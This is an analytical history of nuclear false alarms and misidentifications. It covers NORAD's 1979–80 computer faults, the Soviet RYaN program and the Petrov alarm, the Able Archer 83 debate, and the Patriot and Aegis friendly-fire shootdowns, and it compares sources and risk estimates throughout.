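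Investigators had trouble identifying what the Oregon radar had detected. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet space object now looked "less probable" as the cause, and that the software should have recognised such an object anyway. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body in a low, decaying orbit, without explaining what had changed.

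The conference of March 1980 followed real launches. Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. For one of them, the computers projected an unusual "fan", or area of possible impact, that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes after the conference started, NORAD established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980) mentions only two missiles in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, and thought that convening the conference had been prudent. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, and only the missiles' destination was in doubt.

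### The test program of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The computers automatically sent it to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines.

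Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter is in the file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that direct data from the satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches and that the radars showed no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that the conference settled the matter in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD judged that there was no attack.

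Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's version deserves more weight because, although he had a reason to make the incident sound contained, he was writing a secret report to a president who could check it.

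*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. It calls the popular explanation, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. Investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work. The NORAD commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

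NORAD officers told Hart that they had already recognised the danger of testing on those computers and had asked for a separate test computer. They said the request was refused for "lack of funds", which left a known cause of false alarms in place.

Newspapers reported the incident within days, and on 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a private protest. He called the alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign. On 4 December a State Department official delivered the American reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall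 Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the language gratuitously insulting. The Soviet government answered that it had acted from "profound and natural concern".

### The failed chip, May and June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980, the small computer that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

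On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display at the alternate centre showed 9,000 for only slightly longer. Nobody moved any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later the fault returned and lasted much longer. The sequence below follows Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), where the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructed it from accounts that disagree in places.

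| Eastern time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| about 2:29 | The display clears; SAC has the engines shut down and keeps the crews aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
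| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference; 220 intercontinental missiles then appear, all marked as having already hit |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
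| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens never showed these missiles because those screens received their data by another route. NORAD also could not see what its computer was sending to everyone else. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned soon after the first display, and NORAD answered that it had no sign of a launch. Air Force personnel told the senators that all the posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and each post was seeing something different.

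The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. The Pacific aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD judged the information false and stayed airborne for several hours.

Brzezinski's telephone call probably took place on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the story to November 1979. Kimball and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* give the June date, which fits the hour and the numbers much better. However, Gates told the story second-hand, and he attributed the alarm to a misplaced exercise tape, which was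 the cause of the November alarm.

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the false messages and returned its computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. The new program did not catch the error in time, and SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines.

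This time the Pentagon's conference lasted only two minutes before NORAD's denial ended it, and the president's airborne command post did not move. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. (In a 1981 review of NORAD's computers, GAO placed a threat assessment conference on this date, apparently by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, confirms that the alarm stayed below that level.)

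Engineers traced the three alarms to a 46-cent chip. The diagnosis was good but incomplete because, as Podvig points out, stray 2s do not explain displays of 9,000 missiles or of six missiles. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### The errors that NORAD had not counted

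All the routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted resulted from a real sensor detection or a change to the sensors. The senators expected such detections, and the crews had regular practice in sorting them. NORAD had kept no records before June 1980 of errors that began in computers or communications equipment, so it could only estimate that there were two or three a year. Such records would have shown whether the same machine caused the error each time.

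The uncounted errors were much more likely than sensor detections to cause serious trouble. By NORAD's estimate, three to five of these errors would have occurred in the 18 months the senators examined, and two led to threat assessment conferences. Sensor detections also led to two conferences, but out of roughly 147 possible threats. The numbers are small and the estimate came from memory, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. A heat source that resembles a missile usually produces one puzzling detection, whereas a faulty message could show 2,000 missiles at once on the displays officers used to judge an attack.

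SAC was following a rule that Brown defended to Carter. In the 1950s and 1960s some bombers had always been in the air, but by 1980 they waited on the ground, where a submarine missile could reach them quickly. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) wrote that SAC therefore had to raise its alert on any missile warning, "however unlikely" the warning might later prove. The cost rule supports him up to a point, since starting engines costs little and losing the bombers would be a disaster.

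But SAC also received data directly from the satellites, which should have detected 200 submarine missiles if they had been in the air. The satellites were working and reported none, so an attack was far less likely than the NORAD display alone suggested. The rule let crews act before anyone had weighed this evidence, which was already on a screen in the same room. On 6 June SAC reacted in the same way to a fault that NORAD had been investigating for nine days.

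The repairs addressed both the faulty message and the rule:

- NORAD changed the line-test message so that it no longer contained a number of missiles, and added checks on whether a message had changed on its way out.
- It installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real attack message went out.
- The command posts kept a telephone line permanently open, so that NORAD could quickly contradict a false display.
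- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software until engineers could verify the repairs.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct data before alerting the bombers. A NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), appears to make the rule stricter: SAC would wait for NORAD to express at least medium confidence, or for direct data from the satellites or Pave Paws.

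NORAD had once failed to get a separate test facility. After the November 1979 alarm, officials completed the approvals for one in under two months, a process that normally took 12 to 18 months. The facility began operating in September 1980.

The new rule for SAC rightly relied on direct sensor data, but an attack that first destroyed the sensors would leave no such data to confirm the attack. This may be why the rule applied under most conditions rather than all. Checking a warning against sensor data also doesn't help when the sensor itself is wrong, as a Soviet satellite was in 1983.

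### Was the country close to nuclear war?

Hart and Goldwater said that "in no way" could anyone claim the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, and people had recognised it before anyone did anything irreversible. The senators considered SAC's order for crews to start their engines prudent. Senior leaders would still have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear attack.

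The declassified record supports them on the main point. No sensor reported an attack on 9 November, 3 June or 6 June, and nobody convened a missile attack conference. The claim that officers quickly recognised the error is also credible, because Brown privately gave Carter much the same account.

The record gives less support to the idea that the procedures worked well. The senators said that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference on 3 June "as a way of terminating the incident". Podvig finds this "way too generous", and it is hard to disagree. If every post already knew that the data were false, calling a conference whose procedures could launch a command aircraft was a strange way to end the incident. NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes before that conference began. Podvig argues that the officers followed their checklists because these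 contained no step for a display they didn't trust. The process ran for 33 minutes, although someone could have stopped it at any point.

Brown sounded less comfortable in private than in public. After the November alarm, he assured Carter that the strategic warning system was fundamentally sound and that new restrictions on the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. The following June he wrote, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the new alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was very serious. He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. He remained confident that human safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information, and he wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

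After the November alarm, Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. In June, Odom wanted an outside commission, arguing in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued, in the Archive's summary, that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant to admit faults in how they had organised the system. He also argued that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Brown's assurance in November shows the weakness Sagan had in mind, because it dealt with the test computer and the next false warning came from a different machine.

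A false warning could also provoke a Soviet reaction. In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official could only express hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Hart and Goldwater's finding does not resolve this concern because it was about whether the United States would attack by mistake.

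### What the counts can say about the risk

The annual risk of an accidental launch is the number of serious false alarms a year, multiplied by the chance that one reaches the president as a believable attack and by the chance that the president then orders a launch. The conference counts help estimate only the first two numbers.

None of the 147 possible threats over 18 months in 1979–80 led to a missile attack conference, but this is limited evidence of safety. If each had carried a 2% chance of leading to one, there would still have been about a 5% probability of seeing none. At the 1979–80 rate of possible threats, a 2% chance would mean about two missile attack conferences a year, so the 18-month record cannot rule out a dangerously high rate. No such conference had taken place before then either, which suggests the true chance was lower, but the case for safety has to rest mostly on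 how the system worked, especially the independence of the sensors and NORAD's computers.

The coincidence that worried Sagan can be roughly estimated by assuming that the computers produced three false attacks a year, at random times, each lasting half an hour. The sensors reported 98 possible threats a year, so one would begin during a false attack about once in 60 years. If any routine detection were enough to confuse the officers, the coincidence would occur about once in two and a half years. Half an hour is pessimistic, since the display of 28 May lasted six seconds. The second estimate is also pessimistic because many routine conferences concerned nothing that looked like an attack.

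However, the assumption of random timing is too optimistic for a crisis. Soviet forces might launch more missiles in exercises during a crisis, giving the sensors more to detect, and American officers would have more reason to believe a false display.

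## The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack, 1981 to 1984

The Soviet Union had warning satellites and radars, but from 1981 its leaders also wanted spies to detect an American attack before any missiles were launched. Spies can observe only preparations for nuclear war, and most of these can also have ordinary explanations.

Soviet officers called the search RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". (American documents often write VRYAN, adding the word for "surprise".) Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign-intelligence service, set out the aim in two secret speeches in March and May 1981. He told his officers that the main objective of Soviet intelligence was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive (2018) published the speeches from Ukrainian KGB files. Andropov's successor at the KGB repeated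 the phrase almost word for word, and a version of it appears in a KGB letter of September 1984. The objective covers only missed preparations, and the published extracts don't specify how many false reports would be too many.

Hitler's surprise attack of 1941 had shaped the Soviet high command, and *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) traces RYaN partly to that memory. A newer worry was the Pershing II, an American missile due in West Germany at the end of 1983. Andropov thought it could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. Six minutes is too short to check a doubtful alarm, but spies who noticed preparations for an attack might give days of warning. KGB headquarters wrote that RYaN would lengthen the "period of anticipation" the country needed for "retaliatory measures", which the Archive takes to mean striking first.

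A country needs far stronger evidence to justify a first strike than to justify spying. Suppose the Soviet Union could reduce the damage from an American attack by a third if it struck first. If no attack was coming, a first strike would bring on the other two-thirds of that damage. Striking first would therefore reduce the expected damage only if an attack was more than 67% likely, whereas sending someone to look at a car park is worthwhile at almost any probability. It was therefore reasonable to order spies to miss nothing, as long as nobody applied the same standard to a launch.

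### What officers had to watch

The best evidence of the orders is an instruction that KGB headquarters sent to its station chiefs in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, smuggled out a copy and later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. The instruction listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. By June or September, stations had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, what shelters existed, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They also had to start watching the institutions that would be involved in a nuclear war and report on them at least every two weeks.

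Some of the tasks were sensible, since activity at missile depots might well have revealed a real attack. The Archive considers many of the others very poor indicators. The instruction also warned that an attack would probably come "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc." NATO held large manoeuvres every autumn, so officers could expect to see suspicious activity every year.

Records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, support the document's authenticity. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some officers abroad had to report every two weeks. But he spoke of only "a few assignments", which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* that RYaN was the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history. The project did grow. Stasi notes described by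 Unredacted (2014) show that the KGB received money for 300 new posts, and Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 or 1985 that listed 292 indicators.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) cites examples of the supposed signs of a nuclear attack from a Stasi paper of November 1984. All of them have harmless explanations that are much more common than nuclear war.

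| Category | Signs of a coming attack | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | Full car parks at government offices; former presidents arriving in Washington; protective suits for troops | A budget crisis, a state funeral, an exercise |
| Intelligence | Embassies destroying documents; tighter travel limits on diplomats | A move to a new building, a spy scandal |
| Civil defence | Large blood drives; checks on shelters; museums closing to move their collections | A blood shortage, an inspection, building repairs |
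| Economic | Large assets moving to Swiss banks; mass slaughter of livestock | Fear of inflation, cattle disease |

The Stasi wrote this paper a year after the exercise that made RYaN famous, so Gordievsky's document is the better source for what officers were watching in 1983.

### The computer model

American intelligence also learned of a KGB computer program that scored the balance of power. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The report describes a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength.

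The program fixed American power at 100 and rated Soviet power on the same scale. Its operators thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60 or above, though they would have preferred 70. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, below which the country would be dangerously inferior. By 1984 the Soviet rating had fallen to 45.

The program compared the two countries' strength and did not look for preparations for an attack, so a rating of 45 would have been the same whether or not Washington was planning one. To use the rating as a warning, the KGB had to assume that the United States would attack if it became sufficiently superior. The United States had held a much larger nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked. The operators also could not check whether 40 was the right threshold, because the Soviet Union had never suffered a nuclear attack. The alarm was still dangerous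 because, according to the Board, it was meant to show when a pre-emptive Soviet attack "might be justified".

Miles describes RYaN's computing very differently. He found Warsaw Pact documents that call it a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation", run from a KGB research institute. In October 1983 Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made, and the services did not settle the list of indicators until 1986. The two accounts may concern different programs, one that compared national strength and another that would eventually combine reports from spies. If so, the first could have been running in 1983 while the second was still a research project. Miles has strong evidence about the second program but much less about the first.

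### How the reporting rules produced false positives

A long list of weak signs produces alarms by coincidence. Suppose that each of the 292 indicators has a 2% chance of appearing for a harmless reason in any two-week period. The average report would then contain about six indicators, and a report with none would occur about once every 14 years.

Gordievsky recalled that Soviet stations had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". This rule removed valuable evidence from the reports, namely the officers' doubts. For example, a hypothetical station might hear an alarming rumour in 50% of ordinary fortnights but believe one in only 1% of those fortnights. Before a real attack, it might hear one 95% of the time and believe one 60% of the time. Each report would multiply the estimated odds of an attack by 60 if the station reported only rumours it believed,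 but by only 1.9 if it reported every rumour.

Headquarters would therefore overrate a report by a factor of about thirty if it mistook a compulsory rumour for an officer's considered view. It could also count one event many times. Ten stations might each report a rumour about the same NATO exercise, and treating these reports as independent would multiply the odds of war by about 600, even at the low figure of 1.9 per report.

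It is less certain that headquarters made these mistakes. The Board believed leaders' anxiety led to more reporting, which made the leaders more anxious. But the February 1983 instruction shows only what headquarters asked for. Gordievsky's account of the rule on doubtful information is testimony, and he also said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. The monthly RYaN summaries that survive in Stasi files begin in August 1986, too late to show how anyone weighed the reports in 1983.

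The Stasi records are most useful as evidence that insiders knew about the problem. After talks with KGB experts in August 1984, Wolf wrote of "the problem of not getting deceived" and called for constant checks on whether developments were really a crisis. In his memoirs he called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted in 1985 that American computers often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet leaders should be equally sceptical of a Soviet system. However, Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained in 1983 that the list of indicators was too narrow, although a longer list would have produced more coincidences.

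### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko ("eye"), reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more, all apparently Minuteman intercontinental missiles. Chatham House places the system's control centre at Serpukhov-15, outside Moscow. The duty officer there, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alerts as a false alarm.

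Oko had been on duty for only about a year, and by most accounts it entered service before engineers had fixed its faults. It gave at most 25 minutes' warning.

The likely cause was sunlight reflected from clouds. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds over the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected a much stronger beam towards the sensor. Analysts later worked this out from the geometry and described it as speculation. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. The same clouds would not have produced the same reflection from that position, so the new satellite could provide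 nearly independent confirmation.

Most of what is publicly known about that night comes from memory. Miles relies chiefly on a 1993 memoir by Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence forces, and a 2007 interview with Petrov. He concludes from them that Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgment. According to Physics Today, Petrov later said he dismissed the alarm because an American attack would have used a barrage of missiles instead of five, he doubted the satellite technology, and ground radar showed nothing.

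The radar could only have confirmed an immediate decision afterwards, because missiles from America would not have come within its view for many minutes. The small number of missiles was better evidence, but it helped because this fault happened to produce a small number. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 put thousands of missiles on the screen, and an officer who judged by the number alone might have believed them. Petrov's distrust of a new system would have helped with either kind of false alarm, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack.

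Miles treats the episode as evidence against a war scare. He argues that if Soviet commanders had constantly feared a surprise attack, they would have challenged such a quick dismissal. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a few officers who knew that one satellite system was unreliable could discount its alarm and still believe an attack was possible. The alarm also came six weeks before the NATO exercise at the centre of the dispute.

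### Able Archer 83 and the case for real danger

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to chemical warfare and then to NATO nuclear strikes. British intelligence dated the exercise to 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes those dates, citing a US Air Force report written at the time. Miles gives 7–11 November.

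That year's exercise differed from earlier ones in ways that a listener comparing its signals with those of 1982 would have noticed. A British report of March 1984 noted that NATO had substantially changed its message formats for the move to nuclear war. Messages sent before the exercise also moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert, whereas in previous years the forces had started at the highest stage.

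The main dispute is over how frightened Soviet leaders were and how dangerous their forces' reaction was. Nobody in it has shown that a Soviet launch was imminent, and the Archive, which takes the danger seriously, says there is no evidence that one was.

As its first evidence, the Board reported that Soviet forces did things the United States had previously seen only in real crises, including putting air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists other moves from the report: Soviet forces took nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, increased reconnaissance flights and stopped other flights. The Board reviewed hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets. It was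 less certain how much, writing that military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a hidden attack and that the depth of this concern was hard to gauge.

The Board also criticised the reasoning of American analysts, who had firmly concluded in two 1984 intelligence estimates that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the analysts should have weighed both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This applies the cost rule to an intelligence estimate, and the argument would hold even if the Soviet fear was probably feigned.

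But the Board had no original Soviet documents and had interviewed no Soviet officials, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). It depended on intercepted signals and on Gordievsky to infer Soviet fears.

Soviet sources published since then fill part of the gap. Eight days after the exercise, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for attack. Moscow was campaigning against the new American missiles, which gave him an obvious reason to say so in public. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the point in February 1984, though it attributed part of the judgment to Western observers. General Viktor Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that his and other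 nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours.

### The case against a war scare

Miles argues that Warsaw Pact officers understood the exercise well. An East German military paper written beforehand described the scenario in detail and explained that the nuclear part served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. According to Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff, his colleagues listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real launch order. If they were right, monitoring these communications was a much better way to detect an attack than monitoring blood banks.

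The Soviet leadership also behaved calmly. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came up there. The Archive objects that Andropov was seriously ill by then and ran the country from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

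Miles's argument about timing is less convincing. He says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. But elsewhere in the article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise to 7–11 November, and according to The Week's summary of the Board's report, the alert ended when the exercise did. If either account is right, his argument is much weaker.

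Silence in Soviet memoirs is also hard to interpret. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff in 1983, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, but he named Autumn Forge, the much larger series of exercises that Able Archer concluded, among the most dangerous that NATO held. Miles's side could take his not remembering Able Archer as a sign that it mattered little, but Soviet officers generally knew it as part of Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev also said that he had felt no immediate threat of war.

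Both sides quote Yesin, who said that his headquarters knew NATO was holding an exercise and wasn't preparing a nuclear attack, "although of course we couldn't fully eliminate the chance". Much of the Soviet military probably held roughly the same view. A commander who thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack can have good reason to raise the alert and still say honestly later that he did not expect one.

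### How much RYaN contributed

The only direct evidence that RYaN caused alarm during Able Archer is a telegram described by Gordievsky. He said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters urgently told its stations that American bases had gone on alert, possibly as the start of preparations for a first strike. No copy has turned up in the archives, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember receiving it. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYaN with the exercise. Miles favours an explanation from the historian Mark Kramer, who thinks that KGB sources passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread them. Akhromeyev accused Gordievsky of inventing the story to improve his standing in the West.

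*¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), which also draws on Stasi reports, concludes that the usual view of RYaN as central to the November crisis is "probably wrong". That seems fair, because the Soviet military had its own sources on the exercise and could have gone on alert without RYaN. General Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, thought the KGB might have overstated the tension because it exaggerated what it did not understand.

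RYaN may still have had a slower effect. Nine months before Able Archer, the February 1983 instruction had warned KGB stations to expect an attack disguised as an exercise, which may have made them think one more likely before the first signal arrived. Andropov was also the Soviet leader most likely to listen to such warnings. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, thought that the leaders he had served did not believe an attack could come at any moment, with Andropov the "probable exception." Yet Andropov told Mielke in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

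### Documents released since 2015

Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, wrote the most important new document in January 1989, just before he retired. It prompted the Board's investigation, and the State Department published the text in February 2021. Perroots reported that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles (2021) answered in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that evidence of what the Warsaw Pact believed has to come from the Eastern bloc. He is right about belief, but an alert can be dangerous whatever its commanders believe.

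The State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer from its history, including Perroots's text, after the CIA won a court case over releasing the original. In November 2025 the National Security Archive published the missing pages, along with a previously unpublished CIA report. According to a heavily censored passage in that report, the CIA did not know how far the war scare represented "a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

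The restored pages also contain a reply to Perroots from two senior CIA officials, who called the Soviet alert a "worrisome episode" in response to a routine exercise. Perroots had seen the alert as it happened and recommended no matching increase in American readiness. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. The CIA officials conceded that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

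## Patriot and Aegis: known identification faults and aircraft shot down, 2003 and 2024

Air-defence crews often have less time to check an alarm than officers in a missile-warning centre. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado attack aircraft whose identification equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide whether the object on their screen was a missile heading for their radar. American forces had seen identification equipment fail in many training exercises. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had recurring faults in its own identification equipment, shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was escorting.

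### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it deals with each moving object in five steps:

1. The radar measures the object's flight profile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, this includes speed, range, altitude and angle of descent.
2. A computer compares the profile with stored criteria for different threats, such as ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.
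3. The battery sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Silence counts towards a hostile classification.
4. The control station shows the computer's conclusion as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes.
5. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

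In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the computer's decisions.

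During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a crew following these rules would fire at a friendly aircraft only after mistaking it for a missile.

### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March GMT). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the missile hit. It instantly killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and his navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

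An anti-radiation missile descends towards a radar, and an aircraft landing at a nearby airfield may follow a similar path. Narrower criteria might still have separated the two by speed or steepness, but those in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were, in the board's words, "very broad". The Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

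The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew didn't know because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but an aircrew could use it only if they knew of the failure.

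The coalition also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, to recognise its aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have helped only if the fault had left the Tornado able to answer in that mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board thought that a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF reply.

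Waiting would probably also have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on identifying false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The inquiry found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it judged those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

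### The American F-16 and F/A-18

Later in March, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing". Both sides had probably detected something real but misidentified whose it was.

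By then commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by having Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was supposed to give commanders a chance to check a target again before firing.

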